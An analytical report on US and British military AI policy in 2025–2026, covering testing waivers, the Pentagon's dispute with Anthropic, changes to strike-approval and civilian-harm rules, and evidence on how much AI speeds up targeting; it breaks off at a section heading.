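Critics of the memorandum object that it assumes governance always comes at the expense of speed. They say it lets officials negotiate exceptions to rules that once applied to every system. They add that the new contract terms make the government, rather than suppliers, responsible for managing risk, just as it is losing the purchasing staff who would have to do this work.

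Hegseth had already given the department's answer in a speech at SpaceX's Texas headquarters on 12 January. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that he said the department now treats barriers, including testing, "as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". This argument has merit, because a soldier who goes into battle without a tool that already exists is in more danger than he needs to be, and test reports won't record that danger. An official who approves a faulty tool can also expect more blame than one who delays a good one, so the old system probably did favour delay.

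But this shows only that delay is a risk. Whether it is the largest risk depends on what a tool does and how often it fails, and officials need testing to find out. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago. They argue, however, that shortened testing can slow adoption, because soldiers learn to distrust a model whose faults nobody has identified and work around it. They cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. HalluLens dates from 2025, so current models may do better. The size of the range matters more than either end, since an officer cannot judge a model's reliability with target files from how well it handles his e-mail.

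The department still requires checks on AI's work. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes instructions that took effect on 8 September. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models they used. The instructions also praise AI for speeding up delivery, so their drafters evidently saw no contradiction between speed and checking. They cover writing software but not using it to choose targets.

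The Pentagon's budget request supports the critics. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked to cut the budget of its operational test office by two-thirds. Better methods might let the office test faster with the same money, but with a third of the money it is more likely to test less.

### The July deadline and the orders that followed

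Hegseth gave the priority projects six months to hold their first demonstrations. Kane and Chaudhry, writing in August, report that the department missed this deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status, so the cause is unclear. The tools may have worked badly, or the department may have lacked the staff to run them. The Barrier Removal Board could waive internal rules throughout this period, so either it made little use of that power or internal rules were not the main obstacle.

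Kane and Chaudhry think the department lacks the people and infrastructure to evaluate what it buys. On 1 May it raised the number of AI companies authorised on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. They say its capacity to test these companies' models or give legal advice on them did not grow to match. The presidential memorandum of June that ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 also repeated the demand for new models within a month. It made assurance, the work of ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable, one of four pillars of policy, but did not assign that work to any office or direct any money to it.

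Hegseth again pressed for speed on 30 September, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to ..." he said in the speech, quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the accompanying order, which sets 1 October 2027 as the target date for the command and calls for a new purchasing process built on rapid testing and fielding. Rapid testing is easier to defend than waived testing, provided the testers have enough staff. A further memorandum on 3 December set out milestones, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may not support the plan.

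### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for unrestricted use soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul based on Reuters and Al Jazeera, dates the refusal to February 2026. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The label allows the government to stop its contractors from using Claude. American forces nevertheless used Claude in the war with Iran.

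The department had issued two designations under different statutes, and they were heard by two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found it to be unlawful retaliation. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that she left the department free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from other companies, but not to punish Anthropic for offering those terms.

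On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's decision, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could, in theory, send out updates. The judges also cited tasks that Claude had reportedly refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

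On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed several panels that sided with the executive. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and searches in early December found no decision. The second designation therefore appears to remain in force.

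Michael still defends it. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, which Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes, he said the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities" and complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. That ban is much wider than the two limits over which the talks collapsed. It would keep Claude out of much of the analysis, whereas a ban on fully autonomous weapons requires only that a person approve the strike.

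The department has a fair point that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how armed forces fight, and a model that refuses a task during an operation could get people killed. The department can address both concerns by buying a different model. But the limit that Anthropic defended would have required by contract that a person remain in the approval step. Without it, that protection depends on Directive 3000.09, which requires less and may soon change.

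### Rules waiting in Congress

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would turn some of the department's policies into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill's main requirements are that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", that operators be able to intervene or stop a system, that systems record the data and logic they used to select targets, and that the department collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Yet the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of the same technologies, so its members see no need to choose between fielding AI and governing it.

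O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that Senator Mark Kelly's amendment would write Directive 3000.09 into statute, effectively overriding the revision that Trump ordered. It should also prevent the Barrier Removal Board from waiving the directive's review of autonomous weapons, because the Board can waive only requirements that are not in statute. None of the provisions in these accounts sets a minimum time for reviewing a strike. An officer with three minutes for each proposal could still comply with them, although the records might later show how little he looked at.

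The bill has moved slowly. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the Senate failed to open debate on it in July, and the House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212. Committee staff have since been negotiating a compromise. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong rules in the final text. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on 4 December that negotiators expected to release that text within days, but the article is about chip exports and does not indicate whether the military AI rules survived.

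Both bills expire if Congress does not finish them by 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill the committee based its AI rules on, is in line to chair the committee. Supporters of the rules would then have a second chance to pass them, but Hegseth's orders would stay in force in the meantime.

### Britain's targeting web

Britain started from the same premise as the United States but made a different kind of plan. George Robertson, a former NATO secretary general, led the 2025 Strategic Defence Review with Richard Barrons, a retired general, and Fiona Hill, a former White House adviser on Russia. They recommended building a "digital targeting web" by 2027, a network connecting sensors, decision-makers and weapons. If a ship's radar picked up a threat, the best-placed aircraft, drone or cyber unit could respond. Like the changes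 Brose wants, this would mostly save time spent passing data between systems. The government promised more than £1 billion for the work. The reviewers also wanted contracts for drones and software within three months, a target for fielding speed.

The head of Britain's armed forces made the case more forcefully in June 2026, in his *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026), which accompanied the announcement of a Rapid AI Delivery Task Force. He said the side that adopts technology faster will win, and that today's models could already bring the military decision cycle to "machine speed". His example was Russia's failure to destroy Ukraine's air defences in 2022. Ukraine had moved and hidden them shortly before the invasion, and he thinks Russia might have found them in time with the tools American forces used in Iran. This example supports faster analysis, because Russia's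 problem was not knowing where the targets had gone. He also complained that defence projects spend years on development, testing and manufacturing. He proposed using AI to shorten those stages, which is less drastic than giving a board the power to waive them.

Cole and Wilkinson (2026) note in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that Britain's Defence Investment Plan sets aside more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030. In August the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use these systems, and warn that rapid investment could otherwise undermine the security it is meant to provide.

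Some in Westminster reportedly fear that Washington could use a "kill switch" to disable technology that British forces depend on. The Pentagon similarly worries that Anthropic could change or withhold a tool during a war. Britain has less room to respond because it relies on American technology and will continue to. If its forces also rely on American testing, a waiver from the Barrier Removal Board could leave British commanders with an untested tool, and only British tests would reveal its faults.

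## What has happened to the people and rules that can delay a strike?

Hegseth's AI memorandum of January 2026 did not change how strikes are approved, but the administration had already changed this in early 2025. It gave commanders more authority to strike outside war zones, dismissed the armed services' top lawyers and stopped most work on a programme to prevent civilian deaths. Officials defended the first change as a way to remove delay. The administration had different motives for the other two, and AI had almost nothing to do with any of them.

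### Obama's "near certainty" and Trump's "flexibility"

According to a leaked study summarised in CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, commanders needed approval from seven decision-makers, including the president, for drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. A single refusal stopped the operation. Two independent kinds of intelligence also had to confirm that the target belonged to an approved terrorist group.

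The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (May 2013) set out President Obama's formal rules for attempts to kill or capture terrorists outside "areas of active hostilities", the government's term for places it treats as war zones. An agency first needed a plan for its operations, which lawyers and senior officials from other departments reviewed before the president decided whether to approve it. To add a named person, the agency wrote a profile that had to mention gaps in the intelligence and any contradictory reports. The National Counterterrorism Center wrote its own assessment, and the deputy heads of the main security departments considered the file. The agency's head could then approve the name if his counterparts all agreed and the president knew of it. If they disagreed, or if the target was American, the president decided.

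Before a strike, the agency had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be hurt. It also had to conclude that capture was not feasible. Obama's rules put no percentage on "near certainty", but the standard is much stricter than the legal rule of proportionality.

Most of this work could happen before anybody knew where the target was. As far as the declassified text shows, an agency with an approved plan and an approved name did not have to ask the White House again each time it found the person. If a fleeting opportunity called for something outside the plan, the agency did have to ask. Officials then consulted other departments "as time permits" and the president decided. The slow process of adding a target therefore did not have to delay a strike on one already approved, and the delay mattered most for targets that nobody had foreseen.

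Trump replaced these rules with *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), which the White House said would give the government "flexibility". Under the new rules, agencies sought approval for a whole campaign, and their proposals had to state its expected tempo and how far down the ranks they would delegate approval. The president's approval was required for a campaign against a new terrorist group and in some other cases that are redacted. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, a target no longer had to personally pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans.

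Human Rights Watch (2017) objected that individual attacks would no longer need top-level approval. It also cited reports that forces now needed only "reasonable certainty" that the target was present. The lower standard also saves time, because a drone crew may have to watch a house for hours longer to be nearly certain who is inside. The 2017 rules still required "near certainty" that non-combatants would not be harmed. But Gulf News reported that a review of the rules by Biden's officials found that the principles for certain countries often required only "reasonable certainty" for civilian men.

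Biden suspended Trump's rules on his first day in office and required White House approval for strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. His permanent rules followed in October 2022, in the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*. The president now had to approve both the plan for each country and the names of the people to be targeted. In an emergency, an agency head could ask one of three senior White House advisers for an expedited decision by the president. The rules exempted strikes in self-defence and, according to Just Security, strikes in Iraq and Syria.

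The president's approval of a name for drone strikes normally lasted until the next annual review, and any operating agency could attack that person in the meantime if it met the other conditions. Kokotakis (2023), in a summary for the legal site Lawfare, makes the process sound slower than it was by writing that drone operators needed the president's permission to strike.

| | Obama, 2013 | Trump, 2017 | Biden, 2022 |
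|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a named target | Agency head if all counterparts agree, otherwise the president | Whoever the campaign's approval delegates it to | The president |
| Certainty about the target | Near certainty that he is present | Reportedly reasonable certainty that he is present | Near certainty that he belongs to an approved group |
| Certainty that non-combatants will be unharmed | Near certainty | Near certainty, with reported exceptions for men | Near certainty |
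| Report to the White House | Within 48 hours | Within 14 days of the end of the operation or campaign | Within 48 hours, then in full within seven days |

The longer deadline for reports in 2017 did not shorten the time before a strike, but it meant that officials might not learn of a mistake made early in a long campaign until the campaign had ended.

### More authority for commanders

On 30 January 2025 Trump rescinded Biden's rules and brought back his own from 2017. The official notice to Congress, the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), records the change without giving a reason. In February Hegseth met the leaders of US Africa Command in Germany and signed a directive that eased limits on airstrikes and raids and reduced oversight from Washington. When CBS News reported this, he shared the story and wrote "Correct". It was unclear whether other regional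 commands had received the same directive.

National Security Council spokesman Brian Hughes gave the administration's reason in the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025): "We won't tolerate Biden-era bureaucracy preventing our warfighters from doing their job." According to the Daily Herald, some military leaders also thought Biden's layers of approval were slow and bureaucratic.

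There is a good case for this change. A regional commander can act while the target is still in view. Delegation removes the people above him from the decision, but his own intelligence staff and lawyers still check it. It also makes one officer clearly responsible for the result. In Iraq, McChrystal had found that decisions improved when he let officers below him make them.

However, officials in Washington may know things that a commander doesn't, such as that the man in the compound is talking to people who want a ceasefire. Under the 2017 rules they still consider foreign policy, but they do so when they approve the campaign, which may be months before a particular strike. The argument that deliberation loses chances to strike is also weaker for targets the president had already approved by name. A count of the people who escaped while Washington deliberated would make that argument easier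 to judge. A senior defence official told CBS News that the new process could weaken terrorist groups faster, but that it raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

Hegseth's directive also let commanders choose targets from a wider range of people. Under Biden, strikes had usually targeted the leaders of terrorist groups. A force that may attack more people can strike more often, even if each approval takes as long as before.

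This makes it hard to measure what faster approval achieves. Open Society Foundations, which opposed Trump's changes, counted at least 92 American strikes in Yemen in 100 days after he loosened the rules in early 2017, more than in 2015 and 2016 combined. Quicker approvals, a wider choice of targets, or a president who wanted more strikes may each explain some of the increase. The count doesn't show how many of the strikes hit the right people.

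Delegation is easier to defend when the danger is immediate. In December 2025 Hegseth replaced about ten memoranda on drones over American bases with a single policy. According to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, the new policy gives local commanders discretion to defend their airspace. A drone over a runway may be gone in minutes, and a base commander who has to work out which of ten documents applies will probably act too late.

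Outside review of the newer campaigns has barely begun. Since September 2025, American forces have attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the government says belong to drug traffickers it has designated as terrorists. The Defense Department's Inspector General announced on 11 May 2026 that it would evaluate how Southern Command, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean, runs its targeting cycle.

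### The dismissed lawyers

The administration fired the judge advocates general of the Army, Navy and Air Force in February 2025. Hegseth told reporters that the firings were necessary to prevent "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief". He also said that he wanted the best possible lawyers and did not think these officers were well suited to their jobs.

His explanation is about obedience more than time. A lawyer who calls an order unlawful blocks it rather than just delaying it, and blocking unlawful orders is part of the job. The three officers ran their services' legal branches, but the commander's own staff judge advocate reviews a particular strike, so the dismissals did not remove a step from the kill chain. They may still have weakened the legal review, because a major who has seen generals lose their posts as "roadblocks" has a reason to keep his doubts to himself. The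 dismissals alone don't prove that this has happened.

AlterNet's *Anonymous sources claim Pentagon recklessly cutting key officials out of decisions* also reports a claim that Hegseth has sent other military lawyers to serve temporarily as immigration judges. The claim is second-hand and comes from unnamed people, so it is weak evidence. If it is true, the remaining lawyers have more files to read, and their reviews will be slower or less thorough. The same article quotes Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon attorney, who says that a lawyer advising on operations cannot make lethality the goal, because a lawyer who did would approve every bomb.

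### Advisers on civilian harm

The presidential rules cover counterterrorism, so they do little to protect civilians in a war against another state. The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan was meant for American military operations in general. Lloyd Austin, Biden's defence secretary, issued it in August 2022, with 133 actions that the Pentagon was supposed to complete by the end of September 2025.

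The plan's supporters wanted to place specialists inside targeting teams, according to ProPublica. For the launcher in the orchard, a specialist might tell the staff who picks the fruit and when, and which nearby building families use as a shelter. Red teams, which test a plan by looking for other explanations, would ask what else the metal object could be. Joint Special Operations Command added training on cognitive bias to its mission rehearsals so people would practise doubting their first impression. After a strike, staff would record any civilian harm in a shared database that other units could learn from.

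These specialists advised commanders and had no power to approve strikes. They did much of their work before a target appeared, through training, studies of the local population and changes to doctrine. A specialist who already knows the village can shorten a review, because nobody has to first find out who lives there. A red team can add time if a commander makes its work a separate step. Even so, officials told the Daily Herald that commanders had welcomed the staff.

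### The inspector general's findings

The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), reported in May 2026 that the department had mostly completed six or seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025 (the report gives both numbers). It had fully completed none by the September 2025 deadline.

Some of the problems predated Trump's return. More than a dozen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people. The steering committee did not say which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, more than two years after Austin issued the plan. Its records of progress were also unreliable.

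Then, in February 2025, the acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed to close or sharply reduce the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained and advised the commands. The Army secretary also wanted to abolish the plan itself and the department's policy on civilian harm. Hegseth had still not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the department behaved as if he had agreed:

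- The steering committee, which had met seven times, did not meet again after December 2024.
- The Army stopped paying for the database, which had been on course to open on 1 October 2025, and for the instructors who trained red teams.
- The center lost its leaders and many of its staff, and one regional command had given up most of its own civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025.

The inspector general concluded that the department might be breaking the law, because Congress requires it to have and follow a policy on civilian casualties and to run the center. Officers on the Joint Staff and in the regional commands warned that the cuts made failed strikes and civilian deaths more likely. They saw the programme as useful for fighting as well as for protecting civilians, because attacks on the wrong target waste munitions and take staff away from their usual work.

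The under secretary for policy replied that the center still had full-time staff and so complied with the law, and that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. He refused to draw up a plan for compliance. The inspector general had also asked the Joint Staff to help "expedite" sharing lessons from past civilian deaths. The Joint Staff's vice director wanted that word removed because hurrying could make the lessons worse. The under secretary agreed that standardisation should come before speed.

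Critics disagree about how far to trust the report. A former head of harm assessments at the center called it a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026). Just Security questions the political independence of the inspector general's office, whose previous head Trump had dismissed, but finds that many of the conclusions match earlier research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict. Any bias in the administration's favour would make the office's findings against the department more credible.

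The Pentagon asked Congress in May 2025 to drop the requirement for the center, but Congress had not repealed the requirements when the report appeared. Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm," according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers wrote to Hegseth that his cuts had left the Pentagon unable to comply (The Intercept, 2026).

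Saving time before a strike does not seem to have been the main motive for these cuts. Current and former staff told ProPublica that the department dropped the programme because it did not fit Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality". The administration was also cutting staff across the Pentagon, often without much analysis. Congressional auditors found that at least three defence organisations, including the Joint Staff, had not given Congress the required explanation of their cuts (Defense One, 2026).

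### Where AI comes in

The inspector general's explanation of the delays and cuts does not mention AI. According to a later, unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the center had cut most of its staff and scrapped a records database while it developed an AI assistant to speed up its work. An assistant could help the remaining staff read more reports of civilian harm, but it will have less to draw on if nobody keeps the records. It also cannot replace an experienced adviser who tells a commander that the plan is a mistake.

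The Pentagon lost many of its civilian-harm advisers in 2025, before it used AI to propose targets in the war with Iran. Fewer advisers and more proposals both reduce the attention each proposal can get, whatever the reasons for either. ProPublica notes that the Pentagon had made deep cuts to the civilian-harm programme before the strike on a school in Minab, though that does not show that the cuts caused the strike.

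Hegseth has responded to worries about AI by telling senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," as quoted in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). The law makes commanders responsible for their strikes, but Lyngaas says it sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI. Witnesses at a September hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

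## How much time does AI save, and at which step?

The best-known result for AI in targeting concerns the number of staff needed rather than the time taken. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. It reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 Iraq war.

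Probasco works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The exercises take a cell through most of the kill chain, including narrowing possible targets to lawful ones. They start with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The result comes from exercises, and largely from people who built or used the system. The comparison, as stated, doesn't include the number of targets per hour or an error rate. Satellites, drones and networks also improved in the two decades between the cells, so AI may explain only part of the difference.

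The figure of 1,000 targets an hour that is often cited with this result is a goal. Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. If a cell of 20 people did nothing else, and each decision needed only one of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Which steps Maven shortens

Maven highlights images for an analyst to examine, then sends the analyst's strike request to the person who approves it, to the firing unit, and back to the analysts who assess the damage. Probasco writes that without Maven, soldiers do all this by hand, including requesting and granting permission. Maven therefore saves time in the approval step by delivering the request faster, which doesn't necessarily change how long the commander thinks about it.

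Insiders have made larger claims. Drew Cukor, the retired marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes him and a Pentagon official who says one system now does what used to take eight or nine. It also repeats an unnamed official's estimate that software that recognises objects in images made targeting ten times faster, and that language models added a fivefold gain. These people know the system well, but nobody can check their figures without knowing what they timed.

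Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that AI could turn processes that had taken hours, and sometimes days, "into seconds", though he also said that people would always make the final decision to shoot. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes him without saying which processes he meant. If a person makes the final decision, the whole kill chain can take seconds only if that person also decides in seconds.

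Claims that Ukrainian forces have cut hours to minutes have the same problem. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list Ukraine's Delta system among the tools that gather and sort intelligence from many sources. Such a system can get a drone's sighting to a commander's screen faster. But the time from sighting to explosion also depends on how near the guns are and who may order them to fire, so a figure for the whole interval doesn't show how much of the time saved came from software.

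### Plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has produced more precise numbers in trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). It held three in 2025, comparing the output of tools built by software companies with that of military staff. The problems included choosing aircraft and weapons for a set of targets. Staff call each proposed solution a course of action.

| Trial | People | Software | Quality |
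|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | – | Seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | "On par" with people, but not all workable |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% usable from the best tool, 48% from people |

*Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) calculates a 400-fold gain from the second row by dividing the time by the number of options, which gives one option every 5.3 minutes for people and one every 0.8 seconds for software. But a commander can carry out only some of these options and may need only one, so how soon there is a set to choose from matters more. By that measure, the gain was 120-fold. According to *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the gain at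 only 16-fold, apparently for the same trial. The three figures may measure different things, so none is much use without its definition.

The extra options take time to review. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reviewing the options for one problem at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes, three times as long as people had taken to write three options themselves. The tools also ranked their recommendations, so nobody has to read all 300, but a commander who reads only the top few relies on the ranking to rule out the rest.

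The Air Force's official account is that the software was as accurate as people after only two weeks of development, but Major General Robert Claude told reporters that its options "weren't necessarily completely viable". He said the errors were subtle, such as ignoring which sensor works in the expected weather. The two accounts could both be true, since people also make mistakes. But subtle errors can reduce the time saved, because a reviewer needs more skill and time to find them than to spot an absurd plan. Claude expected the error rate to fall with more development time.

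### The 97 per cent tool

The most striking result came from DASH-3, held in September 2025, and concerned quality as well as speed. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, written by Henley, reports that evaluators judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, against 48 per cent of the plans people wrote. Nobody observed the software inventing facts. These results are good evidence that faster plans need not be worse.

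The comparison put the human planners at a disadvantage, though. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the organisers deliberately took them outside their normal training. Most knew air operations but had one hour, under pressure, to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they normally use. Before the trial they received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons statistics, some of which they forgot or misremembered. Software has a real advantage in not forgetting this material, but the advantage would probably be smaller against a crew who already knew the numbers.

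The developers of the best tool had also cleaned up every spreadsheet beforehand and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The time to produce a plan apparently does not include this work. In a war, somebody would have to repeat it whenever the data changed, unless the force had already put its data in order.

A score of 97 per cent also doesn't remove the need for checking. If the tool produces ten plans and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of being unsound, the chance that at least one is unsound is about 26 per cent. People who get only 48 per cent right need checking even more, so the tool may well reduce the total review work. But a participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point, and the headline times do not show how long it took to finish those outputs.

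Drafting a course of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching an executable plan. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger trial, MASH, which linked three functions: recognising something that calls for action, matching a weapon to it, and drafting courses of action. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, a defence-technology news site, that early trends showed much faster decisions but that analysis was still under way.

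*Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that air battle managers can prepare options that use space or cyber operations but have no authority to carry them out. Better software won't remove this limit. A tool may combine a bomber, a satellite jammer and a cyber attack in seconds, but the plan then has to go to whoever can approve each part. If a tool considers a wider range of options, its best plan may need more approvals.

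### Three days to plan a day's flying

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimated what decision-support systems could do for two planning processes that take days rather than minutes. The systems they propose do not exist, so their figures are informed guesses.

Their first case is supplying artillery with ammunition. Staff have to forecast how much each unit will fire, find out what it has left, order more, and plan a route for the lorries. They do much of this by hand, using reputedly incomplete and inaccurate reports. Maven already holds the list of coming targets, so an extended version could keep a draft order up to date and produce a delivery plan in minutes. Faster targeting makes resupply more urgent, because guns that fire more often run out sooner. Saving time here does not obviously reduce deliberation, since nobody needs to shorten the review of a strike to send shells to the right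 battery.

The second case is the air tasking cycle, which produces each day's orders for aircraft. It takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of flying. These are its notional stages:

| Stage | Hours before flying | What software might do |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Not part of the study |
| Developing and nominating targets | 60 to 36 | Keep one current list for every headquarters |
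| Choosing weapons and allocating aircraft | 48 to 18 | Gather data for planners and schedule the aircraft |
| Writing and sending orders | 18 to 12 | Produce the documents |

The largest specific estimate is for allocation, which means deciding which aircraft, crew and tanker serve which mission. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think that software like the scheduling programs of parcel companies could cut this from 12 to 18 hours to "a few". If "a few" means three, and nothing else changes, the 72-hour cycle would shrink to between 57 and 63 hours. They expect savings in other stages too, but they do not expect software to choose weapons reliably or plan the attacks, so experienced people would still do both.

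Much of the delay comes from handling data rather than from judgement. Headquarters keep their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and security rules often force them to maintain separate copies. A planner with an old copy may not know that a target has moved to the no-strike list, so faster data handling would also protect civilians in such cases. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider getting access to these scattered files harder than writing the software.

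A faster cycle would also let commanders change the target list later. At present the list closes 36 hours before flying, and each late addition can disrupt the schedule of many other aircraft. One of the two researchers saw this repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks in 2003, when he wanted to move existing targets up the list. Those targets already had folders, so they could be hit sooner without less review. But a later closing time would leave less time to examine a target proposed only the day before.

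### What is left when analysis is fast

Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as that part shrinks. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose analysis takes 50 minutes and approval takes 10. If software makes the analysis a hundred times faster, it takes half a minute, but the approval still takes 10. The total falls from 60 minutes to 10.5, so the whole process is only about 5.7 times faster. Even if the analysis were instant, the process would be only six times faster.

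| Illustrative case | Analysis (minutes) | Approval (minutes) | Total | Approval's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 10 | 60 | 17% |
| Analysis 100 times faster | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 95% |
| The same, with approval halved | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 91% |
| The same, with approval doubled | 0.5 | 20 | 20.5 | 98% |

Before AI, a commander who wanted faster strikes had little reason to shorten the review, because halving it would have saved only five minutes in an hour. With AI, those five minutes are almost half of the remaining time, while making the analysis another ten times faster would save just 27 seconds. An officer with orders to shorten the cycle will therefore look at shortening the review next, even if he has no objection to reviews.

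The number of proposals adds to the pressure. With the faster software, one analyst could produce 120 an hour, enough to keep 20 reviewers busy if each proposal takes ten minutes to review.

### Correlations that wait for days

Intelligence agencies seem to have the same bottleneck. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief says analysts may receive a machine's correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to agree, for someone to validate the sources, and for a superior to approve the product. The essay gives no data on how often this happens, but the pattern is plausible. When software links a phone number to an address, the link doesn't show whether the informant who supplied the number is lying, and the officer who does know may work for another agency.

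Not all of those days are spent deliberating. If a file sits in an inbox for 20 hours and somebody then examines it for 30 minutes, a force can save most of the time without shortening the examination. When Alexander cut 16 hours to one minute, the time saved was in delivery. ExecutiveGov reports that Greg Ryckman of the Defense Intelligence Agency also complains of tools that don't work together, and says intelligence for long-range weapons must now be ready much sooner than before. Managers who see only the total delay may cut the 30-minute examination along with the wait. The Cipher Brief essay calls for redesigning the whole process and predicts that trusted judgement and validation will become more valuable as information moves faster. But it adds that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

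Waiting can also have a purpose that measuring time doesn't show. Richard Farnell, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that people can look at the same data and reach incompatible conclusions because their units have different assumptions and authority. If AI speeds up their work before they have agreed on the problem, the result is "tempo without coherence". Agencies spend some of their coordination time finding these disagreements, but Farnell doesn't measure how much.

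### Who gets the saved time?

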